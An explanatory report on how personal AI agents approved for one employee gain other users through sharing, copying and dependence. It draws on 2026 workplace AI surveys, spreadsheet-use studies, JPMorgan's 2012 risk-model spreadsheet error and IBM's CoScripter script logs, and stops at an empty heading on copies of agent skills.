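# Personal AI agents that become shared tools at work

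## How an agent approved for one person acquires other users

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, files, databases or a web browser. Each next step is determined by the output of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can open a file, fill in a form and send a message. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), the wider move to agents began at the start of 2026, when people outside software development started letting products such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the personal assistant OpenClaw manage their calendars, read and write their files, control their browsers and run scripts.

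Office workers now build or set up AI agents for their own jobs, and many employers allow this on the understanding that each agent serves only the person who made it (its maker). This personal-use approval may be explicit, as when a manager agrees to a request, or it may exist by default, because the company's software lets any employee create an agent and nobody objects. Later, colleagues ask to use the agent, make their own version of it or start to build their work on its output, but the approval stays the same. Spreadsheets, scripts and small office apps repeatedly spread beyond their approved use in the same way before AI agents existed. Their makers' experience is relevant to deciding which event or measurement should prompt an employer to review the approval.

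### What a personal-use approval takes for granted

When an employer buys a payroll system, it tests the system, trains the staff and names an owner. It usually does little of this for a personal tool, which is reasonable because the only user provides the safeguards herself.

A purchaser might have an agent that reads supplier invoices and enters the amount, date and order number into the accounts system. Because she placed the orders, she knows that one supplier bills in euros and another lists delivery on a separate line. She negotiated the prices, so she notices mistakes such as an amount ten times too large. She is also responsible for the entries, which go in under her name, and the accounts department will call her if one is wrong.

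Little of this information about the user and her circumstances is likely to be written down. An approval form may list the agent's name and the systems it can reach, but it will seldom record how well the user knows the invoices. When somebody else runs the agent, it can therefore become riskier than what was approved, even though its instructions, model and access are the same.

### Sharing, copying and dependence

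An agent's real audience is everyone who uses it, runs a copy of it or relies on its output. That audience can grow in three ways, each of which undermines a different part of the approval.

When the purchaser shares her agent, by adding twelve colleagues to it or placing it in the team's chat channel, everyone uses the same agent with the same instructions, so any correction she makes reaches them all at once. But the approver assumed that the user would know the data, which is no longer true. A colleague who buys laboratory equipment will run the agent on invoices with layouts that the purchaser never saw when she wrote the instructions. He will not know that she always checks the currency by eye, because she never thought to mention it. Sharing can also widen access to data, since some agents use their maker's logins no matter who runs them.

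Copying an agent gives each user a separate version that can change independently. The laboratory buyer pastes the purchaser's instructions into his own agent and edits them. He may know his invoices better than she could, and in that respect copying is safer than sharing. But copying can leave it unclear who is responsible for faults. If the purchaser finds that her agent enters credit notes as charges and corrects it, the copies keep the fault, and she may not know they exist. Their users did not write the original instructions and may believe that she, or whoever approved her agent, vouches for them. An employer that counts users per agent will not notice the copying, because each copy appears as a personal agent with one user.

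Dependence means that other people's work would stop or go wrong if the tool failed. It requires no new users. The purchaser still runs the agent alone, but the finance department begins to base its weekly cash forecast on the agent's entries. She reviews each week's entries on Friday, which was soon enough when nobody else needed them, but finance draws up the forecast on Thursday. She still catches mistakes as well as before, but now a day late, so the approver can no longer assume that the person who notices an error will do so before it causes harm. When she goes on leave for two weeks, finance also learns that nobody else can run the agent.

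Some evidence suggests that the early steps towards dependence are already common. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,106 employed US adults, run with Ipsos. One in five said AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common of these tasks were analysing data (7.1% of respondents), reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%). Other people often use the results of such work. However, the poll covered all kinds of AI, not only personal agents, and moving a task to AI doesn't prove that anybody's work would fail without it.

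### Direct users, holders of copies and readers

The three routes bring in people who differ in what they can check. Direct users run the shared agent themselves and have both the invoice and the entry, so they can compare the two. People with their own copies can do the same, and they can also change the instructions, which may make the agent better or worse. Readers receive only the output, such as a forecast, a summary, or a number on a slide. They may have no invoice to compare it with and may not know that an agent was involved.

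An employer would have to look in different places for an agent's direct users, copies of the agent, and readers of its output. The agent's sharing settings should list the direct users. Copies appear, if at all, as separate agents, and somebody has to compare their instructions to see that they are related. The agent's own records do not show who reads its output, but the recipients of an email or the viewers of a linked file give some idea.

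Some additions to the audience help. An accountant who reconciles the entries against bank statements is a reader, and she will find errors that the purchaser missed. A direct user with unusual invoices may expose a fault in the instructions that had gone unnoticed for months. Whether a wider audience makes the agent safer or more dangerous depends on how many errors the newcomers add and how many they catch.

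### A worked example: the invoice agent

In an example with invented numbers, the purchaser runs her agent 20 times a week, it makes an error in 2% of runs, and she notices 90% of the errors. The agent makes an average of 0.4 errors a week and she misses a tenth of them, which is one missed error every 25 weeks.

She then shares the agent with twelve colleagues. Each of them also runs it 20 times a week, at the same 2% error rate, but they know the invoices less well and notice only half of the errors. Together they make 240 runs a week, which produce 4.8 errors, and they miss 2.4 of them. With the purchaser's own 0.04, the total is 2.44 unnoticed errors a week, or about one every two working days. The agent now has 13 times as many users and produces 61 times as many unnoticed errors.

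The general formula is a sum over all users:

U = Σᵢ (rᵢ × eᵢ × mᵢ)

Here U is the expected number of unnoticed errors per week, rᵢ is the number of runs by user i, eᵢ is the share of those runs that contain an error, and mᵢ is the share of those errors that the user misses. The value of m is 0.1 for the purchaser and 0.5 for each colleague.

Thirteen times as many users would, on their own, have produced 13 times as many unnoticed errors. The rest of the increase, a factor of about 4.7, comes from the average share of errors missed, which rises from 10% to 47%. The formula also makes it easy to vary the assumptions:

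| Situation | Runs per week | Errors per week | Unnoticed per week | Multiple of the maker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker alone | 20 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Twelve colleagues, as attentive as the maker | 260 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 13 |
| Twelve colleagues who notice half | 260 | 5.2 | 2.44 | 61 |
| The same colleagues, with errors in 4% of their runs | 260 | 10.0 | 4.84 | 121 |

The last row is plausible because the purchaser wrote the instructions for her own invoices, and the agent may do worse on other people's. More accurate software would help, but to bring the 13 users back down to 0.04 unnoticed errors a week on its own, it would have to cut the error rate from 2% to about one run in 3,000.

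The formula gives an average that counts a misplaced date the same as a payment to the wrong supplier. It also doesn't show when errors occur together, as they may in a shared agent, since a supplier that changes its invoice layout can cause errors for all thirteen users in the same week. Readers affect the result only indirectly. An accountant who reconciles the entries lowers the share of errors missed, while a finance team that acts on the entries raises the cost of each missed error.

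Nobody seems to have measured how realistic it is to assume that a colleague misses half of a shared office agent's errors, and the available surveys only touch on the question. In Epoch AI's July poll, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Light editing may mean that the output was good or that people hardly checked it, and Epoch AI cautions that editing is not a direct measure of quality. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) suggests more checking. In its survey of 11,749 white-collar workers, managers and leaders, 52% agreed that AI had increased the time they spend reviewing and correcting its output. Neither survey separated people checking their own agent's work from people checking the work of an agent a colleague built.

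### How many employees use agents and unapproved tools

Surveys from 2026 give a fair idea of how many people could start this process, though most come from companies with something to sell. Gallup, a polling firm that also sells workplace advice, has the most reliable sample, a random one of US employees. In August 2026 it found that 16% used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. These figures cover AI in general, so the share who use agents must be smaller.

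*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), by researchers from OpenAI, Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, uses OpenAI's usage records to count users of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work. Weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Axios reported from the same research that about 17% of active ChatGPT and Codex users at organisations outside OpenAI used Codex, up from just above 0% in August 2025. Usage records are more reliable than people's recollections, but these cover only customers of OpenAI, which sells Codex.

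Surveys that let respondents decide what counts as an agent produce much higher numbers. *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a report from Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access rights, found that 68% of 492 knowledge workers in seven countries used AI agents. The research firm Apprize360 ran the survey for Okta in March 2026. The 68% is a poor guide to the whole workforce because all the respondents had worked with AI in the previous three months, and the survey's examples of agents included Microsoft Copilot, which many people use simply as a chatbot. When BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, asked about employers, 30% of respondents said their organisation had integrated agents into its workflows, up from 13% in 2025, and another 50% reported experiments or pilots. Some of those answers probably describe other software, since 52% also said they had a limited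 understanding of what agents are.

Okta found that 52% of the knowledge workers it surveyed had at some point used AI for work without explicit approval, ranging from 67% in the United States to 31% in France, and that 24% did so regularly. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes a survey by Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services, of 6,000 full-time employees at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Between one-fifth and one-third of them used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Okta's 24% falls inside that range, so about a quarter is a reasonable estimate for habitual unapproved use among office workers at larger firms.

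Of the workers in Okta's survey who used unapproved tools, 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal, 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult, and only 6% had not known that they needed approval. Unapproved AI evidently spreads from colleague to colleague, but the colleagues may not be sharing an agent, since a team in which everyone has a private ChatGPT account would give the same answer.

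Employers have trouble seeing what staff have built. Veeam, which sells data-protection software, surveyed organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 67% reported that employees create autonomous AI workflows that the IT department cannot fully track (Gibson, 2026, *Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis*). *The State of AI 2026* (Osterman Research, 2026), which the data-governance vendor AvePoint commissioned, reports that a far smaller share of organisations in its own survey, 21.1%, could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The two questions differ, and an IT department that tracks most of its agents could truthfully answer yes to Veeam's. Both sponsors sell products for the problem they measured.

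Surveys of this kind rarely include a question about whether an agent is shared. Okta asked its workers about approval, the data they enter and the systems they open to AI. Epoch AI asked people who use AI for work whether their subscription was free, personal or provided by their employer. In the answers, the person who made an agent, a colleague who runs it and a third person who runs a copy each count as one AI user, and someone who only reads the output may not count at all.

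## Office spreadsheets and JPMorgan's 2012 risk model

Researchers who study spreadsheets have long asked how many people besides the maker use each one, which surveys of workplace AI usually don't ask about AI tools. Employees can normally build a spreadsheet without asking permission, as they can with many personal AI agents. Spreadsheets also spread in the same ways as these agents. Colleagues open them on a shared drive, save their own versions or put the totals into their reports.

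### How many people use one person's spreadsheet

*Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2008) draws on 1,597 responses to an online questionnaire. The respondents were graduates of two business schools, employees of three companies, and people on the mailing lists of two firms that sell Excel add-ins. The researchers picked two contrasting groups, each about a tenth of the total. Casual users said spreadsheets were less than critical to their jobs, rated their expertise as less than high and normally built models of under 10,000 cells. Expert users said spreadsheets were critical, rated their expertise as high and normally built larger models.

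| Answer | Casual users | Expert users | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else uses their spreadsheets | 23.4% | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| One other person | 29.1% | 10.1% | 18.8% |
| Two to five others | 41.1% | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| More than five others | 6.3% | 28.9% | 17.7% |
| Their spreadsheets often become permanent assets | 2.3% | 47.4% | 15.7% |
| They always test their models | 8.0% | 53.9% | 24.2% |
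| They never test their models | 40.6% | 1.8% | 17.1% |

Even among casual users, about three-quarters make spreadsheets that somebody else uses. But only 2.3% of casual users said that their spreadsheets often become "permanent assets" for their organisation, against 47.4% of expert users. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups, since they counted people as experts only if spreadsheets were critical to their jobs. The percentages are also shares of users, not of spreadsheets.

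The casual users, who test very little, are the better comparison for someone who sets up an AI agent for her own work. Baker and colleagues did not report how many of the people who never test also have other users, but the table implies that at least about 17% of casual users give other people files they have never tested. That is the share left if every casual user without an audience is among the 40.6% who never test.

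The sample probably overstates skill and sharing, because people who care about spreadsheets are more likely to answer a long questionnaire about them. About 770 of the roughly 7,000 graduates invited from one business school replied, as did 509 of some 20,000 people on the software firms' lists. The researchers did not claim that their respondents were typical.

Thorne and Hancock (2019), in *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use*, gave an adapted version of the questionnaire to more ordinary office staff, in the finance and academic registry units of a British university. Of the 50 people there, 39 replied, and 71% described their experience of building spreadsheets as "some" or less. They nevertheless reported similar numbers of users to the business graduates. About 62% said their files typically had two to five users, and only 14% said there were none. When they shared a file, they mostly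 sent the entire model by email or through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. Emailing a model creates a copy, and 42% of staff also said they started new files by borrowing the design of an existing spreadsheet, along with any mistakes in it.

In the same two units, 59% of respondents never tested the spreadsheets they created, 58% never documented them, and 86% did not know who was responsible for managing the risks. Yet 73% considered spreadsheets very important or critical to their unit. The units supply student data to outside funding bodies and handle the university's budgets.

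Thorne and Hancock also used a script to count the spreadsheets on the university's shared drives. It found 228,704 for about 1,000 staff, excluding those on personal hard disks. Most were probably no longer in use, but the researchers could not tell which. An employer that tries to review every tool its staff have made will run into the same problem. A list of files won't help much without some sign of use, such as how many people opened each file in the past month.

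### Thirteen users and five years

Evidence on how long spreadsheets last comes mainly from Robeco, a Dutch asset management company with about 1,600 employees. Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2010) interviewed 27 people there over four weeks for *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams*. The company's spreadsheets lasted more than five years on average, and an average of 13 analysts used each one. Slightly more than half of the tasks the interviewees described were calculations used to make a decision, such as which shares to drop from a portfolio.

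Eighty-five percent of the interviewees said they often transferred spreadsheets to colleagues, for example when someone left and a successor took over their files. About 70% had trouble understanding spreadsheets they had received. They wanted to know how the sheets related to each other, which cells a formula referred to, and where to type, all of which the maker would already have known.

Robeco's auditors periodically checked spreadsheets in important processes, and professional developers replaced a file with custom software when it became too complex to meet the company's standards on safety, access control or readability. The number of users apparently played no direct part in either step, so a simple file might not have been replaced even if 50 people relied on it.

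The Robeco figures have since been used more widely than 27 interviews at one company can support. Jansen and Hermans (2021) gave a five-year lifespan and thirteen users as known facts about spreadsheets in industry. Robeco is an asset manager whose analysts spent an average of three hours a day in Excel, according to the 2010 interviews, and their files are likely to last longer and be shared more widely than those of a university registry. Most of Thorne and Hancock's respondents said their spreadsheets lasted two years or less.

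None of these studies followed a file from its first day, so they cannot show how many spreadsheets began as private ones and outgrew that purpose. Grossman and Ozluk (2008), in *Research Strategy and Scoping Survey on Spreadsheet Practices*, proposed a more direct measurement. Researchers would ask the maker of each important spreadsheet how often she intended people to use it, and compare her answer with actual use. They would also ask whether anyone else has a copy, whether one person maintains them all, and what would happen if the maker suddenly became unavailable. An employer could ask the maker of an AI agent nearly the same questions.

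### Error rates

Published error rates vary a great deal with the method. Grossman and Ozluk report that a 1993 study by Cragg and King of spreadsheet practice in ten firms found errors in at least 25% of the models. Thorne and Ball (2008) list five studies, published between 1995 and 2000, in which 80% to 95% of models were faulty. These include an audit by the accounting firm KPMG, which found errors in 91% of models, and experiments in which researchers asked people to build models. In a 1987 IBM experiment, nine experienced developers built spreadsheets from scratch, and 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors.

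These percentages count a model as faulty if it contains a single error, so they depend heavily on size. If each formula has a chance p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a model with n formulas contains at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If, hypothetically, one formula in 200 were wrong, the chance of a model containing an error would be about 10% with 20 formulas, 39% with 100 and 92% with 500. A figure such as KPMG's could therefore come from careful makers building large models, and it gives little indication of whether the errors were costly.

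P stays the same when an unchanged file gets new users, but different people are now in a position to notice the error. According to *How do you even know that stuff?* (2025), which draws on earlier research by Caulkins and colleagues, two of the five most commonly reported spreadsheet errors involve inherited files, where recipients either fail to detect an existing mistake or misread the final output. This gives some support to the assumption in the invoice example that colleagues miss more errors than the maker does, but it does not show how many more.

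Questionnaires are a poor way to find such errors because a maker who knew about one would presumably have fixed it. Answers about testing have a similar weakness. The most common method of checking in Baker and colleagues' survey was "common sense", which 67.4% of all respondents used. A maker can also count only the users she knows about, so her answer stays the same if a colleague forwards her file to another department or a manager copies its total into a presentation.

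Studies inside a single organisation come closer to measuring dependence. Thorne and Ball describe two such studies, one at an international company and one at a large trust in Britain's National Health Service. In both, staff took data out of the official systems, changed it in spreadsheets and put it back. The spreadsheets had become part of the infrastructure, and their failure would have seriously affected each organisation.

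### How JPMorgan came to calculate risk in Excel

JPMorgan Chase had formal procedures for approving the models it used, and its reviewers had read warnings about the 2012 risk model before the bank adopted it. The case is therefore a harder test of approvals than one in which nobody reviewed the file.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of excess deposits. Its Synthetic Credit Portfolio held credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. In 2012 the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion on what became known as the "London Whale" trades, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The subcommittee interviewed bank staff and regulators and quoted at length from the January 2013 report by the bank's own task force.

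Like other banks, JPMorgan tracked its trading risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day. The version at issue was a 95% VaR, meaning that losses should exceed the estimate on only five of every hundred trading days. The bank calculated it by averaging the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. The limit on this figure was $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank.

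Keith Stephan, a member of the office's risk management team in London, had designed the existing model. In 2011 Patrick Hagan, the office's senior quantitative analyst, began to develop a replacement. Hagan had a doctorate in applied mathematics but had never designed a VaR model. He worked with the traders, and Javier Martin-Artajo, who asked him for the model, supervised the trading whose risk it would measure. The bank told the subcommittee that this was somewhat unusual but did not violate its policy.

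The bank said it introduced the new model to comply with upcoming international banking rules and to correct an old model that overstated risk. Emails show that managers also wanted lower risk figures. In December 2011, Martin-Artajo sent the head of the office a plan to cut $13 billion from its risk-weighted assets, the measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Changing models was to provide $7 billion of the reduction. Hagan said he felt rushed.

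*The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the task force's finding that the model consisted of a series of Excel spreadsheets that had to be completed by "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another". Hagan did this himself. He told the subcommittee that he never received enough money to build a database that would feed in the trading data automatically, so he entered it by hand each trading day, which often took hours.

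### The conditions on the approval

In January 2012 the traders bought more derivatives, and on January 16 they pushed both the office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. The bank stayed over its limit for four days. Managers presented the new model as the main remedy because they expected it to cut the office's VaR by 44%. On January 23 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, expecting the new model to be in place by then. Martin-Artajo told Hagan to keep up the pressure on the model's reviewers.

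JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which checked models before the bank used them, had found several operational and mathematical problems. It warned that the manual spreadsheet process was "error prone" and "not easily scalable". It asked for plans to fix the problems, with a completion date for each, and one plan required the office to automate the calculation. The office received approval on January 30 even though nobody had set the dates, and it never completed the plans. According to the task force, neither the reviewers nor the office's risk managers later checked whether the office had automated the calculation.

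The testing was also thin. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and looked into any differences. This time the reviewers did not compare the two models' results at all. They did only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with actual results, because the office lacked the data for more. The bank had copied its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), on its emails about the change, and the OCC asked no questions at the time.

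### The formula error and the halved risk figure

One mistake was in the formula for rate changes, which the model used to estimate volatility, or how much prices move. According to the task force, the spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided by their sum, when Hagan had meant it to divide by their average. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every movement. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the spreadsheet would calculate a change of about 4.8% instead of 9.5%.

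The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility and so reduced the VaR. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) described it as a common kind of spreadsheet mistake. A user who saw only the final figure could not have spotted it, because all the estimated losses would have shrunk together, leaving a smaller number that still looked reasonable.

On January 27, the first trading day to which the bank applied the new model, the office's VaR was $66 million. Under the old model it would have been $132 million. The formula may not account for the whole difference, because the method had also changed. The model also contained a component that Hagan had designed and the reviewers had never approved, and the task force found a further error in its correlation estimates. Hagan told the subcommittee that the new model typically gave results about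 20% lower than the old one, and that he didn't know exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old one. When investigators told him that the first day's fall had been 50%, he said he was very surprised.

The office's limit stayed at $95 million. Since the new model reported about half as much risk for the same holdings, that limit now allowed roughly what a $190 million limit would have allowed before. Someone recommended lowering it to $70 million, equivalent to about $140 million under the old model. Managers postponed the decision because they were already reviewing all of the office's limits, and that review was still going on at the end of March.

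The gap widened as the portfolio grew. On April 6 the new model gave a VaR of $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million, about twice the office's limit. Later that month Stephan found another fault, in the market data, that had understated the VaR by about $10 million for five business days. In May the bank went back to the old model.

### What the spreadsheet caused, and what traders and managers caused

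JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion because its traders had bought enormous positions whose prices then moved against them, not because of the spreadsheet. The portfolio was already losing money before the new model took effect. In the last nine days of January it lost money every day, more than $75 million in all. On January 24 Bruno Iksil, the trader in charge of the portfolio, wrote that it had begun to "lose money in an uncontrollable way".

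The false VaR removed an obstacle to buying more. The face value of the portfolio's derivatives, net of opposing positions, rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. Iksil later wrote that the need to reduce VaR had kept him from taking a larger position in January. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the office would have been over its own limit continuously from mid-January under the old model, and that an OCC expert believed the traders would then have had to reduce their risk. Dimon told Congress that the new model had allowed them to take more risk and "contributed to what happened".

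Managers might not have acted on a correct figure. When the old model showed a breach in January, they raised the limit, and the subcommittee could identify no significant step they took to reduce the VaR except changing the model. In early March, a central team at the bank used its own model to calculate that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year under severe market stress. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". Managers also tolerated breaches of other limits, and traders concealed losses for months by overstating the value of their positions.

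In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), published that July during the internal investigation, JPMorgan Chase blamed poor judgment, execution and escalation in its Chief Investment Office, and conceded that scrutiny had not kept pace with the office's activities. On the evidence, that is a fair description of the main cause. The spreadsheet error made a bad decision easier to make and harder for outsiders to see. The error also went undetected for longer because the people closest to it had wanted a lower number and had no reason to be suspicious when they got one.

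### An approval that nobody revisited

Hagan built the VaR model for official use on his supervisor's instructions, and the bank knew from the start that others would rely on it. The case is therefore not evidence of how personal spreadsheets gain other users, but it does show how an approval can go out of date while everyone still treats it as valid.

By the end of March, the model in use differed from the one the reviewers had meant to approve. They had expected automation, but Hagan was still entering the data by hand. According to the task force, he and his colleagues had frequently changed formulas and code with too few controls. The portfolio that depended on the model had tripled in size. Senior managers received daily updates on VaR, and the bank reported a version of it to investors, but hardly any of these readers could have seen the spreadsheets behind the figure.

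Each of these changes could have triggered another review of the model, as could the 50% fall on the first day. The people with authority over the model knew about most of them, but no rule assigned anyone to respond to them. Federal rules already required banks to keep validating the models that determined their capital requirements.

A personal AI agent usually has much less protection than JPMorgan's model had. JPMorgan's reviewers wrote down what was wrong, so investigators could later check each condition against what had happened. When a manager approves an invoice agent in a team meeting, there is no such list, so nobody can check whether the conditions for approval still hold. But JPMorgan's paperwork made no difference while the model was in use, which suggests that longer approval forms would not be enough for agents either.

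After the losses, the bank's board recommended more systematic reports to directors on model approvals, on the setting of significant risk limits and on the response when someone exceeds them, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator. Such reports help if a director reads them and asks the right question. An expiry date on a model's approval relies less on people noticing a problem. If the January approval had been set to expire on March 31 unless the office finished the automation, the traders would have had to ask for a new one, and the reviewers would have had two months of results from both models to compare.

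## Web scripts that IBM employees shared and copied

CoScripter, an IBM research tool for automating chores in a web browser, logged who ran each script, so researchers could directly count the people other than its maker who used it. Most figures on shared spreadsheets depend instead on makers knowing who else uses their files. IBM employees could use CoScripter from November 2006 and the public from August 2007. Lau (2008) wrote in *Social scripting* that CoScripter looked at first like a personal automation tool, but that Lau and the rest of the IBM team wanted people to share scripts as they already shared photos and videos.

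### How recording, posting and copying worked

An employee first installed CoScripter's plug-in for the Firefox browser. While she reserved a conference room, for example, the plug-in recorded each action as a line of plain English, such as an instruction to click the "Search" button. CoScripter could then run the whole script at once or one step at a time. If a line contained the word "you", CoScripter paused so she could do that step herself, such as typing a password.

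A script that contained its maker's phone number would not have been much use to anyone else, so CoScripter gave each user a "personal database" of details, which it first filled from the company's staff directory. When a maker typed one of these details while recording, the script stored the name of the entry instead of its value. When a colleague ran the script, it used the colleague's own number.

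Finished scripts went to a wiki, a website that its readers can edit, and were public unless the maker marked them private. Colleagues could run a script straight from the wiki. They could also edit it, which changed it for everyone, or make a separate copy to change freely.

### How many scripts found other users

Leshed, Haber and colleagues, in *CoScripter*, analysed more than ten months of the tool's logs from inside IBM. Of the 1,200 employees who registered, 601 tried the tool and 54 were still active users, meaning they had run scripts at least five times, had used the tool for a week or more and had used it in the past two months. Of the 307 scripts that users had created, 24% had been run by two or more people and 5% by six or more. But 465 of the 601 people had run at least one script that someone else had created.

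Most scripts had only one user, but most users ran a script that someone else had written. One reason is that a few scripts handled chores that many employees had to do. The logs showed 16 scripts for company processes, such as updating emergency contact details, that each had more than ten users, who ran it only once or twice. People probably didn't depend on these scripts much, since they needed them so rarely.

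One employee had a private script that sent a message through an online paging tool, and he set Windows to run it six times each weekday and three times a day at weekends. The script had only one recorded user, although anyone who relied on its messages also depended on it.

The logs also missed people who received a script in other ways. A manager of support staff recorded tasks in CoScripter and pasted the instructions into emails, because he knew nobody else who had the tool. A communications manager spent two to three hours making two scripts work for other people, then promoted them on a web page for a department of 7,000 employees. An announcement like that would be a good time for another review, because the maker knows about it and it happens before the audience grows.

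*End-user programming in the wild* (Bogart, Burnett and colleagues, 2008) compared scripts written inside IBM with more than 1,400 that early adopters had posted on the internet. According to the paper, many of the internet scripts got around websites' rules or the behaviour the sites expected of users. If an employer overlooks one person's shortcut of this kind, sharing can make it common practice.

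### Scripts that colleagues edited or copied

Other users edited, rated, tagged or commented on fewer than 10% of the scripts in the company's wiki. Some edits were accidental. Leshed and colleagues interviewed eight regular users. One had adapted a colleague's script to a different online tool without realising he was changing it for the colleague too. He later restored the original and made copies to work on. Another had deleted everything in a script and found out only during the interview. He said the scripts in the sidebar "look like examples".

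Copying avoided this problem and was sometimes the only sensible choice. The employee who had changed his colleague's script also copied a script for logging in to voicemail, because his country used a different web application and one version could not easily have served both countries.

A shared script is easier to correct than separate copies. *The social scripting continuum* (Udell, 2007) describes a public script for updating a Facebook status whose fourth step originally clicked a "Password" button. The version on the wiki had been corrected to click "Login", so everyone who ran it from there got the correction. Leshed and colleagues did not report whether people who had copied scripts later made such corrections to their copies.

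### Predicting reuse on the day a script was created

In *Predicting Reuse of End-User Web Macro Scripts*, Scaffidi, Bogart and colleagues tested whether they could predict which new scripts other people would use. They used six months of logs from the public version of the wiki, whose users mostly worked outside IBM, and the first version of each of 937 scripts. Within three months, people other than the maker had run 49% of the scripts, edited 5% and copied 4%. The makers had run only 17% of the scripts again after the first day.

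The researchers listed 35 traits that they could identify from a script or its maker's record when the script was created. Some concerned the task, such as whether many other scripts used the same websites. Others concerned the writing, such as comments, a title, the script's length and the number of details it left for each user to fill in. The rest included the maker's history on the wiki and any conditions the script needed in order to work, such as the user being logged in to a site.

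Many of the traits were related to reuse. Other people were more likely to run a script if it used popular websites or if they had already run the same maker's earlier scripts. They were less likely to run one that assumed the browser was already on the right page. People edited and copied scripts less often when others had run the maker's earlier scripts, perhaps because these scripts worked without changes.

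The researchers turned each trait into a yes-or-no rule, such as whether a script has at least three comments. For each trait, a program chose the cut-off that best separated reused scripts from the rest, and dropped the trait if the separation was too small. It then predicted that a script would be reused if it satisfied a minimum number of rules. Depending on the kind of reuse, six to eleven rules were enough to predict about as well as several standard statistical methods.

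Two figures describe each method. The hit rate h is the share of reused scripts that it correctly flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of scripts without reuse that it wrongly flags. How far a reviewer can trust a flag also depends on b, the share of all scripts that other people reuse:

Share of flags that are correct = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Logistic regression, one of the standard methods, had a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 13% for scripts that other people would run. For copying, its rates were 19% and 1%. Another standard method, naive Bayes, found 55% of the scripts that people would copy but raised false alarms on 17% of the others. Applied to 1,000 new scripts with the same shares of reuse, these rates give:

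| Prediction | Method | Scripts actually reused | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others will run it | Logistic regression | 490 | 372 | 118 | 66 | 85% |
| Others will copy it | Logistic regression | 40 | 8 | 32 | 10 | 44% |
| Others will copy it | Naive Bayes | 40 | 22 | 18 | 163 | 12% |

### Whether an approver could foresee the spread

The results suggest that a manager could make a useful guess about whether a tool will be shared when she first approves it. Without any software, she could ask whether many colleagues do the same task on the same systems, and whether they already use other things the maker has built. But even with the accuracy in the table, she would miss about a quarter of the scripts that other people went on to run, and she would miss most of the copying unless she accepted many false alarms.

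Her predictions of reuse would probably be wrong more often in an ordinary office. Everyone on the public wiki had come to find or publish scripts, so about half of the scripts there were reused. If only 24% of an office's tools found another user, as inside IBM, and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 65% of her predictions of reuse would be correct instead of 85%.

The predictions also did not distinguish a script that one stranger ran once from one that hundreds of people used every week. Scaffidi and colleagues found that scripts satisfying more rules were generally used more by other people, on average. But the wiki listed the most-used scripts first by default, which probably made popular scripts more popular, and nobody can predict that effect by examining a new script. The logs also did not record whether people depended on a script. A forecast can therefore help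 to decide which tools to recheck first, but the absence of a warning is a poor reason to approve a tool with no end date.

### Copies of agent skills

People often copy text from one AI agent to another, such as a prompt, a configuration file or a skill. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to match the skill's description. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Configuration files such as AGENTS.md contain a project's or team's working rules, and the agent reads them in full with every message, according to *@skills* (2026). Installing a skill copies its folder to the agent's own file system, so each user has a separate version.

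Researchers have measured this copying in public collections. In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) found 3.8 million skill files in 282,200 public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 50.5% were exact copies of another file in the collection. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that 14.6% of 137,470 skills from a public directory were exact duplicates. When they also counted renamed and adapted versions, 66.8% of the skills had at least one close relative, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors. However, similarity does not prove copying. One of their clusters contained 61,651 skills, which suggests that the method joined many skills through chains of partial similarity.

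There seem to be no comparable figures for skills that employees copy inside a company, or for prompts they paste from a colleague's agent into their own. The public studies mostly cover software developers, who are used to reusing one another's work, but these studies are still the best available evidence of what happens to a copy when somebody corrects the original.

### Corrections that do not reach the copies

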